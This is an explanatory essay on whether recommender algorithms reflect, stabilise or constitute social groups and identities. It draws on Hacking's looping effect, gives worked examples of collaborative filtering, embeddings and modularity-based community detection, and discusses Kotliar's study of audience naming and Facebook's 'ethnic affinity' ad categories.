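# How algorithmic categories shape groups and group identities in social networks

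## What does it mean to say that an algorithm makes a group?

Recommender systems are programs that select and order the posts, videos, products, accounts to follow and groups to join that each user of a website or app sees. They predict how a person will respond based in large part on how similar people responded before, which involves sorting people by similarity. Sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this sorting only picks up groups that exist anyway, makes those groups tighter and more visible, or helps to produce groups that would not otherwise have formed.

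A case from TikTok shows why this question is hard to settle. The app's main screen, the For You page, shows each user a stream of videos picked by a recommender, mostly from strangers. For *The Algorithmic Crystal*, Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) interviewed TikTok users. One of them, a Mexican woman who had found Spanish very hard to learn, described spending a long time on the part of TikTok devoted to "no sabo kids". "No sabo" is a child's mistake for "I don't know" in Spanish, and "no sabo kids" are people from Spanish-speaking families who never learned the language properly. She liked seeing how many people loved being Mexican, could not speak Spanish, and were coming together over it, though she had no direct contact with any of them.

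Suppose she follows twenty of these accounts and a year later writes "no sabo kid" in her profile. Has the recommender made a group, found one, or shown one woman videos she enjoyed?

### Category, cluster, group, identity

People use the word "group" for at least four different things, and the answer changes with the one they have in mind.

A *category* is a class to which a system assigns people, whether or not they know of it. Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, an essay on classification by machines, lists some interests that Twitter recorded for its author's account, including AI research, Arsenal football club and capybaras. People in the capybara category share a label and presumably an interest in the animals, but that is no reason to think that they have ever met or that many of them know about the label.

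A *cluster* is a set of people whom an algorithm finds similar or densely connected, with no name given in advance. The philosopher Étienne Brown explains in *Recommended Selves* (2026) that most social media recommenders try to determine how users similar to a given user engaged with posts similar to a given post, and that past behaviour counts more than age or location in deciding who is similar. This works without anyone naming the similar users, so ten thousand people who finish frog videos and skip cooking videos could form a cluster for years without any engineer noticing what they have in common.

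A *social group* consists of people linked by ties, shared norms or a shared sense of belonging, and not only by a common feature. A family is a social group even if its members watch nothing in common and a program that sorts people by viewing habits would put them in different categories. Some psychologists define the term more narrowly. In the textbook chapter *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas define a social group as two or more individuals who depend on each other and influence each other through their interactions. By that standard, the no sabo kids and their silent viewer are not a group. Under the wider definition, they are a group if the sense of belonging is shared, so that the people in the videos would also count her as a member. Her own account of her feelings cannot establish that.

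*Group identity* is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. Group identity and ties between people can each exist without the other. Autistic young adults quoted in *‘For the First Time, I Felt Seen’*, a study of what makes social media feel safe to them, got a sense of belonging from "just observing" others who shared their experiences. Workers on a warehouse night shift, meanwhile, may cover for each other every week without any of them thinking of "night-shift worker" as part of who they are.

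Users disagree about what counts as a community. For *I See Me Here*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people who watch mental health videos on TikTok. Some said that the app had real communities, because they felt seen there and less alone. Others saw only pockets of random topics, and one thought that members of a community should at least comment. Some of this disagreement is about TikTok, but much of it is about whether people who share an identity but have no ties to each other count as a community.

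The usual psychological account of how membership becomes identity comes from Henri Tajfel and John Turner. Tajfel's experiments found that teenagers favoured their own group even when the groups were trivial and anonymous. He defined social identity as a person's knowledge of belonging to a group, together with the value and feeling attached to it. Turner's self-categorisation theory, from the 1980s, addresses when that knowledge takes hold. People can think of themselves as individuals, as members of a group, or simply as human beings, and they move between these levels as the situation changes. A group category becomes salient when it fits the situation, meaning that its members seem more like each other than like outsiders, and when habit or present purpose makes a person ready to use it. People then see themselves less as unique individuals and more as examples of the group, and take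 its usual opinions and manners as a guide to their own. The theory does not require them to know any other members. A feed that shows hundreds of people who are alike in one respect might well supply the fit, but this is an inference from the theory and needs its own evidence.

### Hacking's looping effect

Turner's theory explains how people take up an existing category. The philosopher Ian Hacking was interested in what happens to the category once they do. In his London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*, he describes the people being studied as moving targets. Investigators classify them, the classification changes them, and because they are no longer quite the same kind of people, the classification has to change too. He calls this the *looping effect*.

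Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, after a handful of sensational cases. More and more unhappy people then showed the expected symptoms, and later stranger ones. Early patients had two or three personalities; within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added this pattern to the standard symptoms, and therapists began drawing out further personalities as part of treatment. They also settled on a cause, repressed memories of early sexual abuse, and patients then recovered such memories. In 1991 Hacking visited a "split bar", a bar for multiples comparable to a gay bar, though in the 1980s he had been confident that there could never be one.

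The bar matters because a diagnosis had become an occasion for people to meet. Hacking separates two claims about what the diagnosis created. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. The second is that in 1955 this "was not a way to be a person", a way of experiencing oneself and dealing with friends and employers, but in 1985 it was. Believers and sceptics will always dispute whether the condition exists, but both can accept the second claim. The two claims are easier to separate for high-functioning autism. Hacking thinks it absurd to say that no such people existed in 1950, but true that being a high-functioning autistic person was not yet a way to live and to understand oneself. The no sabo kids look like a similar case. People had lost their family's language long before TikTok, but the chance to be that sort of person in the company of others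 may be new.

In *Kinds of People*, a lecture to the British Academy, Hacking (2007) lists five things that interact: the classification, the people classified, the institutions, the supposed knowledge about those people, and the experts who produce it. He complains that philosophers write as if names worked by magic, and he did not believe that behaviour changes simply because someone describes it, which is how the Cosmos essay sums up the multiple personality episode. Clinics, training weekends and television talk shows all supported that diagnosis. Hacking also gave up the idea, which the Cosmos essay keeps, that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class of categories. Any claim about looping therefore needs a history of the particular case, including the institutions involved.

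Hacking's looping effect is hard to apply to recommenders for two reasons. First, most users never see the labels a platform gives them, whereas Hacking's patients knew their diagnosis. The Cosmos essay calls this hidden classification "covert" and argues that people still adapt to how they are treated, much as someone whom everyone treats as an expert may start to behave like one. That is plausible, but the person is then responding to a feed, not to a description of herself. Second, a recommender updates its profile of a user after almost every swipe. If each update counted as a change in the classification, every TikTok session would be a looping effect. In Hacking's cases, the change is larger because people in general come to a different understanding of what it means to be that kind of person.

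ADHD on TikTok is closer to his pattern, because the category has a public name. Two of the people Milton and colleagues interviewed recognised themselves in other people's videos and later received a diagnosis. Meryl Alper, a communication researcher quoted in Northeastern University's *Is TikTok helping autistic people self-diagnose?*, calls a related process "platformed diagnosis": the feed puts autism or ADHD in front of people who had never considered it, and they think it over together in the comments. The evidence for the return half of the loop is thinner. The survey study *A double-edged hashtag* found that people who watch ADHD videos more frequently tend to think the condition is more common and to expect more of its symptoms in people with and without it. The videos could be changing what ADHD means, or people who already see ADHD everywhere could be watching more videos about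 it.

### Reflecting, stabilising, constituting

Hacking's lecture also gives an example closer to groups in the ordinary sense. He imagines officials of the Persian Empire sorting conquered subjects to make them easier to govern. Some peoples, he suggests, would not have existed as a people until the empire had classified, organised and taxed them. Others already existed, and classification "cemented" them, as did revolt, since a people has to hold together to throw off an empire. The story is a model, and Hacking offers no archival evidence for it, but it distinguishes creating a group from strengthening an existing one, two effects that people writing about social media often treat as the same.

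A system *reflects* a group when the ties and the sense of belonging already exist and the sorting changes them little. It has a *stabilising effect* when categorising people makes an existing group more closed, more visible or longer-lasting. It has a *constitutive effect* when categorising people helps create the group that the category names. One platform can do all three at once. The no sabo videos might reflect a circle of friends who had joked about their Spanish for years, make that circle better known, and give a lonely viewer in another city her first idea that there was a group she could belong to.

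Accurate prediction is weak evidence for any of these claims. In the University of Newcastle's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026), which reports interviews with 20 LGBTQ+ adults, several participants said that the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did. If they were right, the recommender had detected something true about each of them, but not necessarily a group. The videos may also have helped some of them realize they were queer. A participant in *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), looking at a map of interests inferred from viewing data, wondered whether the mirror had changed because of the viewer or because of the algorithm, which nobody can determine from one user's experience alone.

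The word "constitutive" is used both for helping to cause something and for being part of what it consists in. A dating agency that introduces a couple helps to cause their marriage, and they stay married if the agency closes. The registrar's legal act is part of what their being married consists in, so without it there is no marriage. A recommender can play either role. When it suggests an account and two people become friends, the suggestion is a cause, and the friendship soon no longer depends on it. But TikTok users also speak of being on a certain "side" of the app, which consists in receiving certain videos. If people on one side came to regard each other as fellow members for that reason, the sorting would partly constitute the group.

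The diagnosis of multiple personality was both a cause and part of what being a multiple consisted in. It caused therapists to look for further personalities. Being a multiple, as a way to be a person, also partly meant understanding oneself by that description, which nobody could do before the description was available. The two relations require different evidence. An experiment that switches recommendations on and off can reveal a cause. To find out what membership consists in, a researcher has to look at whom members and others count as belonging, and why.

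### Five steps for judging the evidence

Studies of groups on platforms measure very different things, so it helps to ask how far along the following sequence a given finding reaches.

1. *A category exists in the system.* Twitter's label for capybara lovers gets this far. So does a cluster that nobody has named.
2. *The system treats the people in it alike.* Users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu whose comments appear in *Making Sense of Audience Change* (2026) describe a feed that keeps people in separate content environments. Their comments record how the feed looks to them; confirming it would take the platform's own data or test accounts.
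3. *Ties form among them.* Follows, replies, messages and meetings count. The paper *I’ve Become More Myself*, based on interviews with 32 adults with ADHD, explores how short-video communities affected their relationships online and offline, but a change in an old friendship is not a new tie between viewers.
4. *They identify with each other.* They think of the others as "us", and membership enters into how they see themselves.
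5. *The group lasts when the system stops pushing.* The platform drops the category, or the members leave the app, and they still seek each other out.

The order is a working tool rather than a law of development, since groups skip steps. The autistic adults who were content to observe had reached identification without forming ties, and a chess club can run for decades without any system having a category for it. Evidence for one step is also not evidence for the next. One interviewee in *I See Me Here* watched videos about bipolar disorder with great interest but was quite sure they did not have the condition. The feed may have treated this person just like viewers who do have it, yet the person did not identify as one of them.

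A group can meet all five conditions without an algorithm having made it. A church choir with a busy Facebook page would meet them, although the choir existed before the page. The conditions test whether there is a group, but working out who or what made it requires asking what would have happened without the system. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, make the same distinction for language, between changes that machine-written text has caused and changes that would have happened anyway. Requiring a group to last can lead to the opposite mistake of overlooking a group that an algorithm did make. If being sorted is part of what makes someone a member, the group will dissolve when the sorting stops, and a researcher who requires it to survive will exclude the case in which the algorithm had the most to do with it.

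## How do recommendation and classification systems sort people?

A platform has several ways to judge whether two people are alike. It can compare what they watched, infer traits such as their age or politics, check whether they belong to the same densely connected part of the friendship network, or count the friends they share. These methods use different data, so they can give different results for the same two people. For example, two colleagues with nine friends in common may never watch the same video.

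### Comparing what people watched

*Collaborative filtering* recommends to a person what people with similar past behaviour chose. It uses a record of who watched, bought or liked what, and requires no information about what the items are.

Suppose three people use a small site with six videos. Ana has watched videos 1, 2 and 3, Ben 1, 2 and 4, and Cleo 4, 5 and 6. The site's program writes each history as a row of ones and zeros, so Ana's is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. *Cosine similarity* is a common measure of how alike two rows are. For rows of ones and zeros, it is the number of videos both people watched, divided by the square root of the product of their two totals. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Ana and Ben share two videos and have watched three each, so their similarity is 2/√(3 × 3), or 0.67.

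To choose a video for Ana, the program scores each one she has not seen by adding up her similarity to everyone who watched it. Video 4 gets 0.67 from Ben and nothing from Cleo, while videos 5 and 6 get 0, so video 4 goes to the top of Ana's screen. The same method recommends video 3 to Ben. Ana's screen shows the video but does not mention Ben.

If each of them watches the suggested video, the similarities change:

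| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.67 | 1 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0 | 0.29 |

Ana and Ben now have the same history, so this program will treat them alike until one of them does something different. Ana's history is also more similar to Cleo's than before, although Cleo did nothing. If the three continued this way, they would all soon have watched all six videos. Real catalogues are far too large for that, but nothing in the arithmetic tends to keep people in separate groups.

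The rise from 0.67 to 1 happened because the program supplied one of the four videos in each person's history. Someone who looked at the site's records afterwards might conclude that the program had discovered two people with identical viewing habits. The records cannot show whether Ana would have found video 4 by herself, or whether she liked it.

### From viewing histories to positions in a space

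Each person on a large platform has seen only a tiny fraction of its content, so two people with very similar tastes may have no videos in common. The cosine similarity of their raw histories would then be 0. Large systems therefore often learn an *embedding* for each user and item. An embedding is a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar users close together.

Training starts from arbitrary numbers. The program uses them to predict who will watch what, compares the predictions with what people did, and shifts the numbers slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this many times. Suppose training gives Ben the numbers (0.8, 0.2), Cleo (0.1, 0.9) and video 3 (0.9, 0.1). To predict a person's response to a video, the program multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers, and adds the results to get the *dot product*. For Ben and video 3 it is 0.72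 + 0.02 = 0.74, and for Cleo it is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Ben gets the video and Cleo probably does not. Two users can now be neighbours even if they have never watched the same thing, as long as the videos they watched have similar numbers.

In real systems, each list usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers. According to *Bridging Systems* (2023), a user's position reflects past behaviour and "by implication, their opinions, preferences, and worldview". *Tube2Vec* (2023) partly tests that implication, using YouTube channels instead of people. For 113 channels, it compared three kinds of embedding with existing political labels, from extreme left to extreme right. On a scale where 0 means no relation between the two orderings and 1 means a perfect match, embeddings built from YouTube's recommendations scored 0.49. Those built from how people shared the channels on social media scored 0.67,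 and those built from the channels' content scored 0.37. The positions therefore carry political information that nobody put there on purpose, but a score of 0.49 is too low to infer anyone's politics reliably.

Training produces numbers without names, and researchers add the names later. For example, *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks* (2023) first places Twitter users close together if they follow similar members of parliament. It then interprets the directions in the resulting space by matching the parties' positions with their scores in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which experts rate where parties stand on various issues. Labels such as "left" and "right" therefore come from the experts rather than from the users whose behaviour produced the space. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025), which uses the same survey, points out that researchers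 usually read a single dimension as some kind of left-right axis, but that directions are harder to identify when there are several dimensions.

### Inferring traits from labelled examples

To work out something specific about its users, such as who is under 18, a platform can use a *supervised classifier*, a program that learns from cases where the answer is already known. Its input is the data the platform records about everybody, plus the known answers for some users, such as people who have proved their age with a document. *Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns, 2020) describes one of the simplest kinds, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by finding the labelled cases most similar to it. If eight of the ten labelled users whose viewing is most like Ana's are under 18, the classifier can estimate an 80 per cent chance that she is too.

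Other classifiers learn a weight for each signal, such as late-night use or an interest in exam tips. The program multiplies each signal by its weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. It checks its predictions against the known answers and adjusts the weights until the errors stop shrinking. Neural networks do this in many layers, which makes it much harder to tell which signal mattered.

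These systems produce a probability, which becomes a category only when somebody chooses a cut-off. The user may then have their account restricted or see different adverts, but often sees nothing that reveals the system has made a guess. *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI* (John-Mathews and Cardon, 2023) cites an example from the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold, in which Google needs only an estimate that a user's behaviour is, say, 74 per cent "female", regardless of whether the user identifies as male, female or non-binary.

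A cut-off can fill a category with people who don't have the trait it is named after. Suppose that 100 of a site's 10,000 users keep bees, and that a classifier correctly classifies 90 per cent of the beekeepers and 90 per cent of everyone else. It finds 90 beekeepers but wrongly adds 990 other people, so only one in twelve members of its "beekeeper" category keeps bees. An advertiser might still be happy with the category, since only one in a hundred of the site's users keeps bees, but treating it as a group of beekeepers would be a serious mistake.

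John-Mathews and Cardon argue that these systems are moving away from the stable categories of older statistics. They compare two datasets for deciding who should get a loan. An older German dataset describes 1,000 past applicants by 20 variables, one of which sorts their work into five classes. A newer one contains shopping records, phone use, GPS movements and social media posts. The newer dataset has no list of classes to which applicants belong, which makes it harder to show that the system treats one class of people unfairly.

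Whatever data they take in, classifiers still sort people into categories. The loan systems, for example, sort people by whether they are likely to repay. *Do We Trust What They Say or What They Do?* (2024) predicts the party of American Twitter users from their posts and from about 6.5 million links among them, such as follows, replies and likes. Of the 21,015 users in its data, 586 politicians and 2,976 others have a known affiliation, which is always either Democrat or Republican. A classifier trained on those labels can assign a party to each of the other 17,453 users, but it cannot classify anyone as "neither" because the labels set the two categories in advance.

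Platforms can also learn about people indirectly by classifying the posts they see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in September 2025. When one part of the code is switched on, it attaches 13 annotations from Grok, X's language model, to every post, including a political inclination with values such as left, right and neutral. A comment in the code states that this label does not affect recommendations, and the audit found nothing in the release that contradicts it. But the code can also log each viewer's ID with the number of left, right and neutral posts they received. This logging is off by default, and the audit could not determine which settings X uses. If X switched it on, it would have a political record of each viewer's feed without running a classifier on the viewer. The code does not define left or right,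 so the classification of each post depends on Grok's output.

### Finding communities in a network

*Community detection* divides a network of people or accounts into sets based on the ties between them. "Community" is a technical term here, and it usually means a set with many ties inside it and few to the rest of the network.

A program needs a score to tell a good division from a bad one. The best-known score is *modularity*, which measures how much denser ties are within the parts of a network than chance would give. For a given division, modularity is

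Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Σ means that the program calculates the bracket for each group and adds up the results. Here m is the number of ties in the whole network, L is the number with both ends inside the group, and d is the sum of its members' tie counts, including ties to outsiders. L/m is the share of all ties that fall inside the group. Every tie has two ends, so the network has 2m ends, and d/2m is the share belonging to the group's members. Its square is the share of ties that would fall inside the group if everyone kept the same number of ties but the ends joined up at random.

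In a network of eight people, Dora, Eli, Fay and Gus form a ring in which each is friends with the two people next to them. Hana, Ivo, Jun and Kim form another. Dora and Hana are also friends, and this is the only tie between the rings. Each ring has four ties, so with the extra one m is 9. For each ring, L is 4 and d is 9, because three members have two ties and one has three. Each ring therefore adds 4/9 − (9/18)² = 0.444 − 0.25 = 0.194 to Q, for a total of about 0.39. Putting all eight people in one group gives a Q of exactly 0, and splitting each ring into two pairs of friends gives about 0.19.

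A computer can try every possible way of dividing eight people into groups, but it can't do this for millions, so it needs a shortcut. The most widely used one is the *Louvain algorithm* of 2008, which Schindler and Fuller (2023) explain step by step in *Community as a Vague Operator*. The algorithm begins with each person in a separate group, visits everyone in random order, and moves each person into a neighbour's group if that raises Q. When no such move raises Q, it treats each group as a single point, adds together the ties between groups, and repeats the process. It stops when nothing more raises Q.

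In the first round, the program might pair Eli with Fay and Dora with Gus, and pair off the other ring in the same way, which brings Q to 0.19. In the second round, joining the two pairs within each ring adds about 0.10 per ring, and Q reaches 0.39. Joining the two rings would return Q to 0, so the program stops with each ring as its own group, which is how most people would have divided them.

Other networks have no single best division. If six friends form a ring, dividing them into two sets of three scores 0.17 wherever the cuts fall, and so does dividing them into three pairs. Five different divisions therefore share the top score, and Louvain can return any of them, depending on which friend it starts with. In larger networks, the program can also settle on a division that no single move improves, even though a much better one exists. Two researchers who run the same program on the same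 data can therefore report different communities without either making a mistake.

The result also depends on the program's settings. Many programs let the analyst multiply the second term of the formula by a chosen number. If that number is 2, the four pairs score higher than the two rings. Increasing the size of the network has the opposite effect. Suppose that Dora and her friends are part of a larger network, in which strangers form another 32 ties among themselves. The total is now 41, and merging the two rings raises Q. The eight people are now one community instead of two, although nothing about them has changed. This is an example of modularity's *resolution limit*, its tendency to miss small communities in large networks. Schindler and Fuller mention alternatives that avoid this limit, and a newer algorithm, Leiden, that is better at keeping each community well connected internally.

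In one study, the Louvain algorithm divided a Facebook network of 4,039 users and 88,234 friendships into 16 communities, ranging from 19 to 548 people. According to the study, network scientists would interpret these as friendship groups, but the method uses only the ties between users and no other information about them. There is also no generally accepted definition of a community. Some methods group people who are densely connected, while others group people who have the same role in the network. The second kind could put two night-shift supervisors from different cities in the same community even if they had never met.

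X groups popular accounts by their shared followers, so a community it detects can be very different from a set of friends. X's help page *Communities Recommendations* describes the system, called SimClusters. For every pair of popular accounts, the program calculates the cosine similarity of their followers, as for Ana and Ben but with followers in place of videos. It then deletes the weak links and runs community detection on the rest, assigning each of the top 20 million accounts to at most one cluster. The accounts in a cluster need not follow each other. Two chess columnists who dislike each other would probably be in the same cluster, because the same people follow both.

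Ordinary users get their positions from the accounts they follow. In a simple version, someone who follows six accounts from a chess cluster, three from a baking cluster and one from a local news cluster has the numbers 6, 3 and 1 for those clusters and 0 for the rest. Posts get their positions from the people who like them. A new post starts at 0 for every cluster, and each like adds the liker's numbers to the post's. The system would therefore classify a post about bread as largely a chess post if most of its likes came from chess fans.

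X writes that it discovers around 145,000 communities in this way. But somebody sets the number of communities before the algorithm runs, so the figure isn't evidence that X's users form 145,000 groups. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the published code also doesn't show what each cluster means. In 2023, Twitter reported that the communities ranged from a few thousand users to hundreds of millions, so the largest are better described as audiences. It also reported that it updated the communities every three weeks and that one user could belong to several.

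These clusters can still lead people into more familiar kinds of groups. Users of X can start and run Communities, which have moderators, rules and members. According to the help page, X recommends Communities partly by how similar their SimClusters numbers are to the user's, so a person who has never heard of SimClusters may get a recommendation because of it.

### Suggesting people to each other

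*Link recommendation* means suggesting accounts to befriend or follow. In its basic form, it needs only the friendship network. The program counts the friends that a user shares with each person they are not yet connected to, and ranks those people from most shared friends to fewest.

In the first ring, Dora is not friends with Fay, but they have two mutual friends, Eli and Gus. Hana is the only mutual friend Dora has with Ivo or with Kim. Fay is therefore Dora's top suggestion, and everyone else's top suggestion is also the person opposite them in their own ring. If everyone accepted, all four people in each ring would be friends with each other, and Q would rise from 0.39 to 0.42. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond to such suggestions in practice.

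Facebook suggests new friends through a feature called People You May Know. In 2017 the company told Gizmodo that it based the suggestions on more than 100 signals, and its help page named mutual friends as the most common reason. Other reasons included belonging to the same Facebook group, being tagged in the same photo, having the same school or employer, and being among the contacts that the user had uploaded. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, updated in December 2024, describes a system that first gathers candidates, such as friends of friends and members of the same groups, and then ranks them by how likely the user is to respond.

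Instagram suggests accounts based on a user's interests and interactions, according to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, so a user who likes enough posts about bread may be shown a baker on another continent with whom they have no mutual friends. Facebook suggests groups based partly on which ones a user's friends have joined, according to Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*.

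Unlike the other techniques, link recommendation shows users people they could add as friends. Collaborative filtering would show Ana Ben's video, while link recommendation would suggest Ben himself, with a button for adding him. It is therefore the most direct way for calculated similarity to lead to a tie between two people.

### Feeds that keep no list of groups

The newest large feeds combine several of these methods, and some contain nothing resembling a list of groups. X rewrote its feed in January 2026, after the release that Bekavac and Mayer audited. In the description published with the code, updated in May, X (2026) claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb.

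When a user opens the feed, the program first collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts from strangers, one neural network turns the user's history of actions such as likes and replies into an embedding, and another turns each post into one. The program selects the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. It then removes posts such as duplicates, old posts and those from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a larger model based on Grok predicts the probability of 15 responses, including a like, a reply, a follow, a block and a report. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for responses such as blocking, and adds the results. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the program shows the posts with the highest totals.

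Outsiders can follow this design, but they cannot reproduce the feed X's users see. When X published the new code, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted that the training data, the final model and the weights were missing. X added a small trained model in May, so people can run the process themselves. But without the weights used in the live service, nobody outside X can tell whether a reply counts for more than a like.

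The program behind X's feed filters and ranks posts for one user at a time. This fits the account in *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg et al., 2025), which describes search engines, recommenders and moderation tools in general as combinations of filtering and sorting. No step in the program sorts people, but they end up sorted as a side effect, because users with similar histories get similar embeddings and therefore similar posts.

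Strictly speaking, such a system does not categorise its users, because it gives each user a position in a space rather than membership of a class. If Ana is in the same class as Ben, and Ben is in the same class as Cleo, then Ana must be in the same class as Cleo. Similarity need not follow this rule. At the start of the example, Ana was close to Ben, and Ben had something in common with Cleo, but Ana and Cleo had nothing in common. Each user has a slightly different set of neighbours, and there may be no point at which one group ends and the next begins.

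In a looser sense, the system may categorise a great deal, since it treats people in the same small region of the space similarly whether or not anyone has drawn a boundary around them. How far these regions amount to groups depends on how users are distributed. If users form dense clusters separated by gaps, most reasonable methods will find the same clusters, and it makes sense to say that the system has sorted people into them. If users are spread out evenly, whoever draws the boundaries decides where they go.

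Researchers can easily draw a boundary between groups. *Quantifying the Echo Chamber Effect* (2023) uses the standard k-means method to divide social media users into two camps, for and against, by their positions in a space. The analyst chooses the number of clusters in advance, so k-means would return two camps even if people were spread evenly. Finding two clusters therefore isn't evidence that two camps exist. However, the study compared its results with political labels from AllSides, a service that rates the leanings of news outlets, which provides some protection against this error.

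X also still uses explicit categories. The 2026 release includes classifiers that label posts as spam or sort them by subject, and the program uses the topics that a user has chosen to follow. But much of the sorting that matters to users may have no label within the company. A woman who says she is on the "no sabo" side of TikTok could be the first person to name that region.

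## How does a statistical cluster become a named kind of people?

Users sometimes name a region of a feed themselves, as TikTok users do when they talk about its "sides". A company that sells profiles of people can't rely on users to supply names. Its clients want to reach groups such as sports fans or frequent travellers, but a clustering program produces numbered sets, so someone has to examine each set and name it.

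### Thirty kinds of people

The ethnographer Dan Kotliar studied Israel's data analytics industry, where people make such decisions. Between 2013 and 2018 he interviewed 40 data scientists, programmers, marketers, executives and investors, attended industry conferences and hackathons, and took four courses in data mining. In *Coding Against Culture*, Kotliar (2017) argues that language and social expertise still matter in algorithmic sorting, though programmers and critics often describe it as no longer needing either. He also argues that traditional categories remain central even though algorithms can produce countless new ones.

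*Data orientalism* (2020), a later article by Kotliar, illustrates this with a company he calls Extractive, which sells profiles of phone users to companies in China, Singapore and the Philippines. According to its chief data scientist, many phone users there buy prepaid SIM cards, so the phone companies know almost nothing about them. Extractive gets them to log into an app through Facebook, links their phone numbers to their Facebook accounts, and sorts them by their likes, shares and comments. Its staff call the method "language agnostic" because the program uses the structure of Facebook's data, without needing to interpret the text of posts.

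The program could have divided these people into any number of groups, but the company settled on 30 for the entire world. A vice-president told Kotliar that "we can't really have a million tiny groups" if the company wanted to sell its technology. The names are always in English, and include "techie", "hipster", "artsy", "sporty" and "globetrotter". Kotliar thinks they reflect the outlook of a well-off, globalised class of consumers. He compares them to the lifestyle types that American market researchers developed in the 1960s and 1970s, though the likeness doesn't establish where the staff got the names. None of the 30 groups is ethnic or national, and Kotliar suggests that such categories might have looked political and hurt sales.

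Some of the executives had crude ideas about their customers. One said there were no computers in China, and another said the problem of privacy "doesn't exist" in East Asia. Kotliar calls the first executive's remarks racist. These stereotypes seem to have affected the business plan, including how much data the company felt free to take, more than they affected the category names, which don't refer to any culture.

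A name can suggest things that aren't in the data. Suppose one of Extractive's clusters consists of people who post from several countries a year. The name "globetrotter" suggests a tourist with money to spend, but the same posting record would fit a Filipino sailor, or a domestic worker in Singapore who flies home to Manila whenever she can afford it. The vice-president suggested that banks could use the 30 groups to judge whether people would repay a loan. A bank that lent to "globetrotters" because they sounded rich might overestimate their ability to repay.

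Another vice-president cited a demonstration in Singapore, where a senior manager looked at his own profile and agreed that he loved sports, as proof that the system worked. This is weak evidence, because it is one man's response in a sales meeting and "sporty" is a broad and rather flattering label. The episode better illustrates the purpose of the names, since clients had to recognise themselves and their customers in them.

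*The return of the social*, which also draws on Kotliar's fieldwork, concludes that the industry joins clusters and labels arbitrarily, and that it is implausible to treat a named category as an explanation of what the algorithm found. "Arbitrarily" seems too strong in the case of a man whose Facebook activity really was about sport. A safer claim is that several names usually fit a cluster about equally well, and that whoever chooses between them has to rely on something other than the data.

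### Facebook's "ethnic affinity"

At Extractive, people named the clusters after they had formed, but Facebook appears to have started with the names. The Washington Times (2016) reports that Facebook began letting advertisers choose their audience by "ethnic affinity" in November 2014, with categories for African Americans, Asian Americans and Hispanic Americans. Phan and Wark (2021), in *What personalisation can do for you!*, date the categories from 2016, but they also discuss a campaign for a film released in 2015, which supports the earlier date.

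Facebook assigned users an affinity, such as African American, based on the pages they liked and the posts they engaged with, as ATTN's *Here's How Facebook Could Let Advertisers Racially Discriminate* explains. It did not ask them for their race. The company insisted that the categories were "based on affinity, not ethnicity". A spokesperson told Ars Technica that an African American affinity meant that users liked African American content, and that Facebook could not tell advertisers those users were Black.

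This may well have been an accurate description of who got the label. A white teenager who liked enough hip-hop pages could presumably get it, and a Black accountant who used Facebook only to discuss fishing might not. But it doesn't explain why Facebook chose these three categories. Phan and Wark point out that they resemble census categories. If the aim had been to sort people by cultural taste, there should have been a category for fans of country music or Irish dancing. McEwan (2024), in *Stuff (Is Something) White People Like*, notes that Facebook had no affinity category for white people. It seems unlikely that a program grouping Americans only by what they liked would have produced categories for exactly three minorities and no one else.

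Advertisers used the labels much as they would have used race. Universal promoted *Straight Outta Compton*, the 2015 film about the hip-hop group N.W.A, with different trailers for different affinities. The version for African Americans opened with the group's name and, in Phan and Wark's description, presented its members as community leaders who turned anger about injustice into art. The version for the "general population", meaning people who were neither African American nor Hispanic, showed guns and clashes with the police. Universal's head of digital marketing explained that this audience didn't know N.W.A but knew Ice Cube as an actor and Dr. Dre as the face of Beats.

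In October 2016 two ProPublica journalists bought a Facebook advert aimed at people looking for a home, and excluded everyone in the African American, Asian American and Hispanic affinity categories. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits racial discrimination in housing adverts. Two weeks later Facebook announced that it would disable the categories for adverts offering housing, jobs or credit. Fortune (2016) quoted Facebook's chief privacy officer, Erin Egan, as saying there were "many non-discriminatory uses" even in these areas. *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (Associated Press, 2016) described the filter simply as "ethnicity", dropping Facebook's distinction between ethnicity and affinity.

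The restriction didn't work well. In February 2017 Facebook introduced a program to detect housing, job and credit adverts and required advertisers to promise not to discriminate. It also renamed the categories "multicultural affinity". That November, ProPublica managed to place another discriminatory housing advert, and Washington State sued. In August 2018 Facebook removed 5,000 targeting options in response to another suit. In 2019 it settled with civil rights organisations and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode.

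Facebook dropped the affinity categories altogether in August 2020. It said it was removing options that few advertisers used, and recommended targeting by language or culture instead. Phan and Wark attribute the decision to years of criticism and lawsuits. Both explanations could be true, since barring the categories from three important kinds of advertising would itself have reduced their use.

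### Did Facebook make a race out of data?

Phan and Wark think this history exemplifies a new way of producing racial categories. In *Racial Formations as Data Formations* (2021), they argue that race now emerges as an "epiphenomenon", or by-product, of classifying and sorting. A platform can group people who behave alike and treat them alike without data on who is Black, and this gives them a race within the system. Phan and Wark are responding to the sociologist Paul Gilroy, who argued in the 1990s that people should be able to give up the idea of race because medical scanners show bodies at a scale at which they are all the same.

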